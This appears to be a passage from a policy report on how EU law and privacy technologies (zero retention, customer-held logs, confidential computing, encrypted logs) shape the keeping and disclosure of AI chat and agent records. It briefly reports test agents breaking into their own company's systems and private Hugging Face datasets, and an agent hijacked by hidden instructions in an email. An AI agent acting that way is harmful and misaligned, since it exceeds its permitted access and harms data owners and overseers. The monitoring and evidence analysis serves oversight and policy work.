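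Copies made for a safety inquiry could be easier to obtain. If METR stored Nora's session on its own computers, the Act would probably not cover that copy, and a regulator or a private litigant might try to get it with an ordinary subpoena. Keeping the session on OpenAI's premises would avoid creating a second copy.

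## European law: duties to delete and duties to keep logs

If Nora lived in France, METR's copy of her session would keep most of its legal protection, because European data protection law applies to whoever holds personal data. The fact that she gave the data to OpenAI voluntarily would matter much less than in the United States, and the same law would limit what OpenAI may do with it.

### Why Europe has no third-party doctrine

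The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. People do not lose these rights by giving information to a company.

Five years after the US Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Maryland*, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, took a different view of telephone records. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), it accepted that a telephone service could record dialed numbers for billing, but held that giving those records to the police without the subscriber's consent interfered with private life. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), it found a violation of the right to private life where police had obtained the name of the subscriber linked to an IP address without a court order. American police can usually get that information with a subpoena.

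An interference can still be lawful if legislation provides for it and it is necessary and proportionate. European courts therefore spend less time on whether the government conducted a search and more on whether it had a good enough reason and adequate safeguards.

European law also treats a company's own monitoring as an interference with fundamental rights. The European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), a regulation on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse, describes even voluntary scanning this way. The same scanning would raise a Fourth Amendment issue only if the government was behind it.

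The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including opinions and inferences, so it applies to Nora's prompts, the agent's memory and the safety classifier's score. Police and intelligence agencies mostly operate under separate rules.

### The GDPR applied to Nora's session

Suppose Nora lives in Lyon. OpenAI's *Civil user data requests* names its Irish subsidiary as the data controller for users in the European Economic Area, so that subsidiary is responsible for complying with the GDPR. The subsidiary's records on her include the memory entry "Goes to the clinic by morning train" and the chat itself, which a classifier has flagged for self-harm.

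| GDPR rule | Memory entry | Flagged chat |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis: the company needs one of six permitted grounds | Its contract with Nora, or her consent | Its legitimate interest in preventing misuse |
| Purpose limitation: no reuse for an incompatible purpose | Personalizing later answers | Checking for misuse and acting on it |
| Storage limitation: no longer than necessary | While Nora uses memory and the entry is still useful | Briefly if the flag was wrong; longer if it was right |
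| Erasure on request | Usually required | The company may refuse while it has a strong enough reason to keep the chat |
| Special categories, including health data: banned unless an exception applies | Nora's explicit consent | No exception clearly fits |

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to show that it needs the data and that the user's rights do not outweigh its interest. OpenAI has a good argument for checking whether people use its service to write malware, but a weaker one for looking for evidence on behalf of the police. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, treat helping law enforcement detect crimes as its own legitimate interest, because this is unrelated to its business. If the law required the company to help, it could rely on that obligation instead. American courts make a similar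 distinction under the government-agent rule, but there a link to the police makes constitutional limits apply, while in Europe it can remove the company's legal basis for processing the data at all.

Health data is the biggest difficulty for safety review. The entry about the train probably counts as health data, even though it does not name an illness. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies reveals health data, even if the customer might be buying it for someone else. A regular trip to a clinic supports a similar inference.

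OpenAI can ask Nora for explicit consent to remember such facts. But consent is a poor basis for misuse monitoring, because users must be free to refuse or withdraw it, and criminals would do so. The GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life applies to health data only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and most people who write to a chatbot about suicide are able to. Another exception covers substantial public interests, but it requires EU or national legislation.

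Legislators could fill this gap. In June 2026, the EU adopted amendments to its AI Act known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, one amendment lets companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in any AI system, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. Adopting a similar provision for misuse monitoring would be more honest than pretending that users have freely agreed to be monitored, and the provision could limit who reads the chats.

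The storage rule sets no fixed number of days, so each company has to justify its own period. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged chats is defensible for a confirmed criminal who may return under another name, but hard to justify for a chat that a reviewer has already cleared. Keeping a self-harm score for seven years is even harder to justify, because the chat behind it will be gone and the GDPR also requires companies to keep data accurate.

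A user's request for erasure is simpler for memory. If Nora withdraws her consent and OpenAI has no other legal basis for keeping the entry, the company must delete it without undue delay and normally tell her within a month what it has done. The audit that retrieved deleted facts after 48 hours therefore does not by itself prove a violation. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member-state law, so the American court order to preserve deleted chats would not have qualified. OpenAI would have needed another exception, such as the one for legal claims.

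Nora can also demand a copy of her data. This right could cover the entry "Seriously ill," which her memory page does not show. If her sister is the one who is ill, the entry is wrong, and Nora could have it corrected.

Nora's sister has the same rights, although she never used ChatGPT. The GDPR exempts Nora's private correspondence, but the exemption doesn't cover OpenAI when it processes that correspondence for her. On a strict reading, OpenAI would need an exception for health data before its agent could open the sister's email, because only Nora has consented. Regulators are unlikely to adopt that reading, since much the same objection would apply to ordinary webmail. Saving the diagnosis to memory is harder to defend than reading the email once. But the sister can use her rights only if she finds out that OpenAI has her email, and OpenAI may be unable to find her data in Nora's account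 without searching Nora's private chats.

### What regulators have decided

The best-known European case against OpenAI ended without resolving any of these questions. In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and was not open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The authority also accused the company of failing to report a 2023 breach in which some users could see the titles of other people's conversations.

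A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* explains that the ruling was only about jurisdiction. In cross-border cases under the GDPR, a company answers to the regulator of the EU country where it has its main establishment. Ireland recognized OpenAI's subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian investigation was still open, and the judge held that Italy should then have passed the case to the Irish regulator. Other national regulators had already transferred their files. The judge decided the case on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal.

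Italy's regulator had more success against Replika, the companion chatbot in the memory audit. In 2025, it fined the developer, Luka, €5 million for lacking a legal basis, giving users inadequate information and failing to check their ages. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had accepted in December 2024 that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI models, depending on the facts. Both give some guidance on how to justify collecting chats, but little on how long a provider may keep a flag raised in error or whether an agent may remember a relative's illness.

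Ireland will probably have to settle such questions for OpenAI, and critics say the Irish regulator is slow. The campaign group noyb, quoted by PPC Land, calculated that the regulator had collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it had announced against large companies, though many were under appeal. Nora has stronger legal rights than an American user, but she may wait years for anyone to enforce them.

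### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

The AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to keep logs for some systems, which it classifies as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration or access to essential services. It is also high-risk if it is part of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, an organization that uses it professionally.

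| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases |

The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). These logs must record the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events matter, and the Act does not state whether the logs must include full prompts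 or retrieved emails.

These rules probably don't cover Nora's agent, because sorting a private inbox and booking a train are not on the list. They would cover an employer that used the same model to rank job applications.

Even those employers have time to prepare, because the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions a grace period under which many existing systems will stay exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

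### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines, which are 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

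The provider must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This is closer to a duty to preserve evidence than anything in California's or New York's law. But it might not protect an agent's memory, because a background process can rewrite it without anyone intending to investigate or change anything. Regulators could solve this by requiring the company to save a copy of the memory as soon as it learns of an incident.

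artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the article as in force since August 2, 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the postponed dates. The duty therefore has little practical effect for now. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 and had not finished it by the summer of 2026.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes that Article 55 separately requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026. It would be difficult to decide whether the Hugging Face break-in was a serious incident. Nobody was hurt, but the agents entered private datasets, which might count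 as a breach of fundamental-rights law or as serious harm to property. Article 55 does not require companies to keep session logs for six months.

### Which duty prevails

Suppose an employer in Lyon uses an AI system to rank job applicants after the rules take effect. A rejected applicant who mentioned a disability in her cover letter asks the employer to erase her data after one month.

The AI Act and the GDPR seem to defer to each other. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both set out the six-month minimum for keeping logs, which applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data." But the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that EU law requires it to keep.

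The most sensible reading is that the AI Act justifies keeping a log for six months, while the GDPR limits what goes into it. The employer could keep the time, the version of the system, the applicant's score and a code for her application, and delete the cover letter from the log. If she alleged discrimination before the letter was deleted, the employer could keep it, since the GDPR has an exception for legal claims. But she might not complain until the fourth month, after the letter was deleted, and the remaining log would show her score but not what had influenced it.

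This compromise does not help with consumer agents, because the AI Act imposes no logging duty for them to balance against the GDPR. If an email with hidden instructions hijacked Nora's agent, OpenAI could argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping recent sessions for security, but the sister's health data would make that argument harder.

Six months may also be too short, because Anthropic did not find Claude's January break-in until August. That break-in was recorded in test logs, which the GDPR would rarely prevent a company from keeping for years, because the tasks in them are invented. For customers' sessions, a company could delete most content after a few weeks and keep times, destinations and tool names for longer. This would lose some evidence, but investigators could still find out which customers an incident had affected.

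### Government access under the e-Evidence Regulation

Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed criminal investigators in one member state to directly order a provider in another to hand over stored data, wherever the data is kept. The regulation applies in every member state except Denmark. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) describes two types of order. A European Production Order requires the provider to disclose data. A European Preservation Order requires it to keep specified data for 60 days, extendable by 30, while investigators prepare a request.

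| | Name and other identifying data | Content and traffic data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order disclosure | A judge or a public prosecutor | A judge, or a prosecutor with a judge's approval |
| Which offenses | Any criminal offense | Offenses with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and certain listed crimes, mainly attacks on computer systems |
| Normal deadline | 10 days | 10 days |
| Emergency deadline | 8 hours | 8 hours |

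Nora's chats are content, so a judge would have to approve an order for them. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and investigators must be able to get the same data in a similar domestic case. The three-year threshold covers even ordinary theft in France, which carries a maximum sentence of three years.

In some cases, authorities in the provider's country also receive notice and can refuse the order, for example if it would reveal privileged communications or clearly violate fundamental rights. But investigators do not have to notify them if the crime took place in the investigators' own country and the person whose data they want lives there. If French police suspected Nora of a crime in Lyon, Irish authorities would normally have no chance to object. OpenAI would struggle to object for her, because providers usually receive a certificate instead of the order itself and see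 little of the reasoning behind it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.

A demand like the Maine warrant would be hard to classify. The user's name is identifying data, which a prosecutor can order without a judge's approval, but OpenAI could find it only by searching the content of other people's chats. Requiring a judge's approval would be safer.

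The regulation does not name AI chatbots, and whether it covers them depends on what they do. According to Reed Smith's *Understanding the scope of the e-Evidence Regulation and Directive*, an online service is covered if its users can communicate with each other, even through a secondary feature, or if it stores or processes data for them and storage is a defining part of the service. A service whose users can communicate only with the provider does not meet the first condition. The Government of Ireland leaves each company to assess its own services.

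ChatGPT probably qualifies. It keeps a searchable history, uploaded files and memories, and people return to it partly for these. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) gives this view some support by arguing that ChatGPT is a hybrid kind of hosting service under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI also introduced group chats in late 2025, which let users communicate with each other. The case is much weaker for a business connection that stores nothing after each answer.

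Such a service would have little to hand over anyway. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes that orders cover only data the provider already has when it receives them, and that the regulation does not require anyone to retain data in advance.

The system also started with gaps in national law. Salgado and his colleagues reported in June that many countries had not passed the laws it requires, so investigators might not know where to send an order. American companies may also face conflicting legal duties, because the Stored Communications Act generally bars the providers it covers from giving content directly to foreign governments. A provider can object on that ground, and a European court then weighs the two countries' interests. The EU and the United States are negotiating an agreement that could remove the conflict.

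OpenAI can also contact the police without an order. OpenAI's *Law enforcement policy* (2025) allows its Irish company, like its American one, to disclose data in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

### The exception for scanning private messages

In Europe, messaging services need special permission to scan users' conversations. Since December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, has covered webmail and messaging apps. A temporary exception let these services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse, but it expired in April 2026 after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026).

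The exception returned on July 31 and will last until April 3, 2028. *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, explains that in July 314 members voted to reject it and 276 to keep it, but rejection at that stage required 360 votes, a majority of all members of Parliament. EDRi objects to scanning the messages of people who are not under suspicion.

The European Parliament and Council attached strict conditions to the revived exception. It excludes audio and any communication protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the people in the conversation can read. Software may scan text for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the message is about. A person must confirm previously unknown material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The company may keep flagged data for at most 12 months.

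None of this appears to apply to an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. EU law defines these services as ones that let people exchange information with each other, and Nora is writing to a machine. OpenAI therefore does not need the exception to scan her prompts, and it lost no permission when the exception lapsed in April. It only has to comply with the GDPR. A group chat among ChatGPT users might be different, because it is much more like a messaging service.

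As a result, a diagnosis has stronger protection from scanning when Nora sends it to her sister on a messaging app than when she types it into ChatGPT. That difference is hard to justify, since the text is equally private. Letting AI companies analyze meaning is easier to justify, because a chatbot has to process what Nora wrote in order to answer, and a classifier that could not identify the subject would be useless against weapons plans. The other conditions would be easier to apply to chatbots. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged chats is twice the maximum that legislators allowed for suspected child abuse in private messages, and a regulator could reasonably ask why Anthropic should keep a chat wrongly flagged for malware for longer.

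Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reported on December 1 that the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. They had not yet agreed on whether voluntary scanning could cover new material and grooming, or whether it should be limited to specific targets and require a judge's approval. Their next meeting was scheduled for December 8.

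## Encrypted and zero-retention AI services

A company can also avoid demands for data by no longer holding it. In July 2025, Google moved Location History, the record that led police to Okello Chatrie, from its servers to users' phones. Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data, as the Supreme Court noted in a footnote. The change did more to stop geofence searches than the ruling in *Chatrie*, which left open whether a warrant can authorize them.

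The police can still get a warrant for a phone and read the location records on it, but they need a suspect first, and in Midlothian they didn't have one. A month before the ruling, Jim Harper (2026), in *Chatrie After-Action*, advised people to "lock up your stuff" because the law would not protect them. He was right that the Court would give little guidance on geofence warrants, but too pessimistic about the outcome, since the majority reasoned broadly about what people do on their phones.

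Google could make this change fairly easily because a phone can store its own location records. An AI service could similarly keep Nora's chat history and memory entries on her phone, which would send the relevant parts with each new prompt. But the most capable models are far too large to run on one, so prompts to them would still have to leave her phone.

### Why the model needs readable text

When Nora sends her sister an end-to-end encrypted message, her phone scrambles it, the company's server passes it on without needing to unscramble it, and her sister's phone unscrambles it. A chatbot's server has to produce a reply, which the model does by calculating which words are likely to follow the ones it received. Encryption hides the patterns those calculations depend on. Meta acknowledges that large AI models, which often run on servers instead of phones, currently require users' requests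 to be visible to the provider.

Some cryptographic methods can compute on data while it stays encrypted, but they are not yet practical for large models. Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) that existing privacy techniques either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower. If a technique were 1,000 times slower, an answer that now takes five seconds would take about 83 minutes.

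Practical designs therefore let some computer read the prompt, but they differ in who controls that computer and what it keeps.

| Design | Who can read the prompt while the model works | What remains afterward | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the user's device | Only the user | Whatever the device saves | The device and its software |
| Zero data retention | The provider's systems | Nothing at the provider, with exceptions | The provider's promise |
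| Logs held by a business customer | The provider's systems | Some or all exchanges, in the customer's storage | The provider and the customer |
| Confidential computing | Software inside sealed hardware | Often nothing; sometimes a history that only the user can unlock | The chip maker, the software and the people who check it |

### Models on the user's device

If Nora ran a small model on her laptop to sort her inbox, OpenAI would have nothing to review or hand over. The police could still seize the laptop, and the train company would still have a record of her booking. The model would also be less capable.

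Agents that work continuously are harder to move to a phone or laptop, because these devices can run out of battery or lose their connection. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), for example, describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects.

A small local model could instead remove private details before the rest of the text goes to a larger one. OpenAI has released a model called Privacy Filter that masks eight types of information, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. It could hide the name of Nora's sister, but none of the eight types covers health, so the diagnosis would remain.

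### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the provider's computers process the prompt as usual but do not store it. OpenAI offers this only to approved business customers. It also promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its staff cannot review the content. Customers cannot directly verify either promise.

OpenAI's developer guide lists several exceptions to zero retention. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in an uploaded image, the company keeps the image for manual review. Some of the model's intermediate calculations may stay on the machine, encrypted, for up to 24 hours. When a customer asks for a long answer to be generated in the background, OpenAI stores the answer for about ten minutes so the customer can collect it.

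For agents, the most important exceptions to zero retention are features that have to store data, such as OpenAI's interfaces for running agents and storing conversations. If an agent sends data to an outside tool, that tool's own retention policy applies. A business can therefore avoid leaving a log at OpenAI much more easily when it asks a single question than when it runs an agent there for a month.

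Both companies also make exceptions for safety. Under its 30-day minimum, Anthropic excludes six models from zero retention by default: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the more restricted Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The temporary exemption for eligible businesses covers the three Fable models, generally for internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse. Anthropic still checks each request automatically as it arrives.

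OpenAI may exclude a model from zero retention for a particular customer after telling that customer in writing. It may then keep encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. This exception suggests that OpenAI could open the logs for a court. OpenAI may instead keep content that its classifiers flag, and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity."

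These policies do little for Nora's personal account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's new system for businesses does not cover consumer ChatGPT. Her closest option is a temporary chat, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days.

### Logs held by the customer

The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic are introducing for businesses resemble Google's change to Location History, because they move the records to the customer but keep the monitoring. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* explains how OpenAI's version, called Private Safety Processing, works. When a classifier flags an exchange or the system samples it, the software encrypts the exchange and keeps it in the customer's cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where these records are. If the customer also uses its own encryption key, OpenAI's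 key alone cannot open the record.

OpenAI then receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert and decide whether to share the conversation, for example to appeal a ban. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also analyzes data in the customer's storage and sends flags to the customer. Anthropic says the system looks for signs of stolen credentials and of attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons.

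Sampling should work better for long campaigns than for single conversations. Suppose the system saves a random 1 percent of the exchanges that no classifier flags. A spying operation that made 5,000 harmless-looking requests would leave about 50 in storage, perhaps enough to reveal a pattern but not to work out everything the operation stole. If someone discussed a violent plan in 20 messages and no classifier reacted, the chance that the system had saved any of them would be only about 18 percent.

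Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that OpenAI's system detects misuse but does not give a business a forensic record, and that zero retention makes the customer responsible for keeping evidence. A careful bank may do this better than OpenAI would. A small company might discover after an incident that it had kept only the flagged and sampled exchanges, which had since expired.

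A reverse warrant for prompts would be much harder to carry out under these systems. The police could no longer ask OpenAI to search every customer's text and would have to approach each company separately. They could still ask OpenAI which accounts had triggered an alert about weapons, since OpenAI receives that information.

However, an employee may gain little privacy. If Nora used a work account to ask how much of her sister's painkiller would be dangerous, the system might send the alert to her employer. Someone in her company's security department could read her question, even though OpenAI's staff could not. Prosecutors could also demand the record from the employer, which might be less willing than OpenAI to resist.

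### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt data when they store or send it. But Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that data is traditionally readable in a computer's memory while a program uses it, so anyone with privileged access to the machine can see it. Confidential computing runs the program in an isolated part of the hardware. The processor encrypts the memory there and keeps the keys inside itself, so even the company operating the machine can't get them.

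Biderman and colleagues designed a chatbot service that works this way. Its main steps are also typical of commercial systems:

1. The user's device and the sealed hardware agree on a temporary key that nobody else has.
2. The hardware proves that it is genuine and running in its sealed mode. Commercial services usually also send a digital fingerprint of the software, which the device compares with an approved version.
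3. The device encrypts the prompt, and the sealed hardware decrypts it.
4. The model writes an answer, which the hardware encrypts before sending it back.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. The servers delete each request after answering it, and Apple's engineers have no tool for logging in to read requests. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and its devices send data only to servers running that software. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones, and Google says it can't read the data. Each company designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so users depend on outside experts to check its claims.

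WhatsApp's Private Processing also hides who sent a request. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the app first obtains anonymous credentials, which prove that a request comes from a genuine user without identifying them. It then sends the request through a relay that hides the user's network address. This makes it difficult for Meta, a hacker or a government to single out one person's requests and direct them to a compromised machine.

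In May 2026, Meta used this system to launch Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with its chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that "not even Meta" can read the conversation. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports that WhatsApp can still see that someone used the feature. The police might therefore be able to learn from Meta that someone used it, but not obtain the conversation.

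Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, keeps the user's encryption key on the user's device. Freedom of the Press Foundation adds that people with technical skill can check the code running on Confer's servers. Proton, which is known for encrypted email, encrypts saved conversations with its chatbot so that it can't read them later. But a contributor to the forum discussion *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* points out that Proton's systems can access the text before they encrypt it. Proton's users have some protection if someone later demands their history, but they have to trust Proton during the conversation.

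Sealed hardware reduces the need to trust a provider but doesn't remove it. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the machines extracted secret keys from sealed systems built on Intel and AMD processors. The public checks can also fail. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public logs for verifying Private Processing and found that 30 were still in their initial state and 10 had not been started. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could have confirmed that Meta couldn't read chats, though it doesn't show that Meta could.

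If the police served a warrant on a service that worked as promised, the company would have no readable chat to give them. The government might then ask a judge to order the company to rewrite its software. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help unlock an attacker's iPhone, but it withdrew the demand after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided the issue. Rewriting a sealed service would be harder to keep secret, because the new software would have a different fingerprint that researchers might notice.

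### Plans for encrypting ChatGPT and Claude

Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but gave no date (Axios, *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*, 2025). In November, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company's long-term plans included client-side encryption, in which the user's device encrypts messages. The commentary *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* connects Stuckey's post with OpenAI's fight against *The New York Times* over users' chats.

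Stuckey also wrote that automated systems would look for safety problems and that a small team might review the most serious ones, such as threats to someone's life. Reviewers could read those messages only if the software sent them copies or someone besides the user could unlock them. Users could not judge what the encryption protected them from until OpenAI explained which method it would use. As of early December 2026, OpenAI was not publicly known to have released encrypted chats to consumers.

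Anthropic is not publicly known to have announced a similar plan for Claude, but it has published research with the security firm Pattern Labs. Their *Confidential Inference Paper* covers protecting both users' data and the model itself. Sealed hardware could stop a thief from copying Claude from a server's memory, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to develop it even if customers don't ask for more privacy.

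### Monitoring without access to the chats

Some misuse monitoring would still be possible if the provider couldn't read or keep conversations.

| Method | Could it find a campaign across many accounts? | Could it support an inquiry months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inside the sealed hardware | Only if it can remember and link requests | No, if it saves only a score |
| Refusals | No | No |
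| Coarse counts | Perhaps, but not who was behind it | Only to show when a trend began |
| Reports by users | Sometimes, if a victim notices | Yes, if the user kept the conversation |
| Short-lived encrypted logs | Yes, while the logs last | Only if someone preserved them in time |

A classifier can run in the same sealed hardware as the model and check a prompt before the model answers. Connecting one prompt with the next is harder. WhatsApp's anonymous credentials protect users by hiding which requests come from the same person, and they would do the same for a spy. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic found suspicious patterns only because it could compare requests over time. Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials that stop working after repeated abuse, which could shut out one account without identifying its owner. But the provider would not learn which other accounts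 belonged to the same group or whom to warn.

A model can decline to write malware or direct a suicidal user to a crisis line without keeping a log or alerting anyone else. Apple's *Expanded Protections* describes a similar system already in use for children who receive nude photos, in which the phone analyzes the image itself and sends no sign of what it found to anyone else. A private response like this may be enough for a person in crisis. In the Tumbler Ridge case, it could have interrupted the conversation but would not have alerted the police.

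Counts can reveal changes that no single conversation shows, such as a sudden rise in requests about breaking into a certain type of server. A provider that publishes only large totals protects most users but can't trace the rise to an account. Zero-retention providers can trace some unusual activity to an account because they normally still have account and usage data. For example, Anthropic could have noticed an account making several requests per second even if it had stored none of the text.

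Users can report what happened to them if their own devices keep a copy of the session. If an email with hidden instructions hijacked Nora's agent, she would have good reason to give investigators that copy, even months later. Such a copy is good evidence when the user is the victim, but much less dependable when the user is the attacker. Incognito Chat deletes conversations by default, so even a victim might have no copy to share.

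### Encrypted logs that open under set conditions

A provider could preserve more evidence by keeping encrypted logs for a short time and limiting when anyone can open them. Suppose OpenAI stored Nora's sessions for 30 days and shared control of the key with an independent body. OpenAI could open a session only if the automated system had found a serious pattern and the independent body agreed. The software would record each opening, and OpenAI would later tell Nora unless that would endanger someone.

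Parts of this design exist. OpenAI's business system can require the customer's key as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens stored business data, although its own staff decide whether to open it. Neither company is publicly known to offer consumers logs that need an outsider's approval to open.

Thirty days would be long enough for an inquiry like the one into the espionage campaign, but not for an incident discovered months later. A victim's report could pause deletion while investigators decided whether they had grounds to read anything.

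The main weakness is that any key that opens a log for safety reviewers can also open it for someone else. A court could order both keyholders to cooperate, and a government could pressure the independent body to approve more requests. The design would still be significantly better than an archive that one company can open alone, because a hacker or dishonest employee would need both keys. But a provider using this design could not truthfully say that nobody else could read the chats.

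### The security risk of large archives

Providers usually write retention policies with their own reviewers in mind, but a thief can use the same stored conversations. If the hypothetical provider with 100 million conversations a day kept each one for a month, it would hold about three billion. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys.

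Systems built for lawful access also attract spies. In 2024, US officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-approved wiretaps. An archive of flagged chats would be a tempting target because the provider would already have selected the most sensitive material. AI agents add to the risk. Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 attacked the company's own systems and Hugging Face.

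Moving logs to customers replaces one large archive with many smaller ones. Some businesses will protect theirs badly, but a single theft will expose fewer people. Storing nothing is even safer against theft, but it removes the records that could show what a hijacked agent did.

This privacy also reduces public accountability. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinize an AI system if even the company can't see what people asked. If Incognito Chat encouraged someone to commit violence, the victims' families might have no record of its advice, and Meta could truthfully say that it had none. Regular testing by outsiders could reveal some dangerous behavior but would not prove what the chatbot told a particular user.

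### Lessons from the dispute over encrypted messages

Technology companies and governments have argued for years about searching encrypted messages for child sexual abuse material. In 2021, Apple announced a plan for iPhones to check photos for known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Security researchers objected that governments could later demand searches for other material, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

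The objection also applies to a classifier inside a sealed AI service. A system that can report a chat about biological weapons could be changed to report one about abortion or a protest. Publishing the software's fingerprint would show outsiders that the software had changed, but not necessarily how. Publishing the classifier itself would help people avoid detection, so providers have a reason to keep it secret. An independent auditor could inspect each new version and publish the list of subjects it reports, which would make it harder to add subjects secretly.

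A chatbot has to analyze Nora's words to answer them, whereas a messaging app can deliver her message to her sister without any analysis of what it says, so scanning that message exposes it in a way the service doesn't require. A chatbot classifier that only blocks an answer inside the sealed hardware therefore reduces her privacy much less than one that sends her name to OpenAI or the police. Rules for encrypted AI services should focus on what leaves the sealed hardware, and users should know what can leave before they start typing.

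The dispute also showed how much harm a false alarm can do. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed a father's account and alerted the police after he photographed his son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. An encrypted AI service would have even more trouble correcting such mistakes, because its staff could not read the conversation before banning the user.

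In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali argues that encryption and sealed hardware can support strong safety checks without making human access the default. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this technology, lists appeals and incidents among the problems still to be solved. A service could handle appeals by letting users unlock only the conversation that caused the ban. Nora could then show a reviewer her question about the painkiller without giving OpenAI access to her sister's emails.
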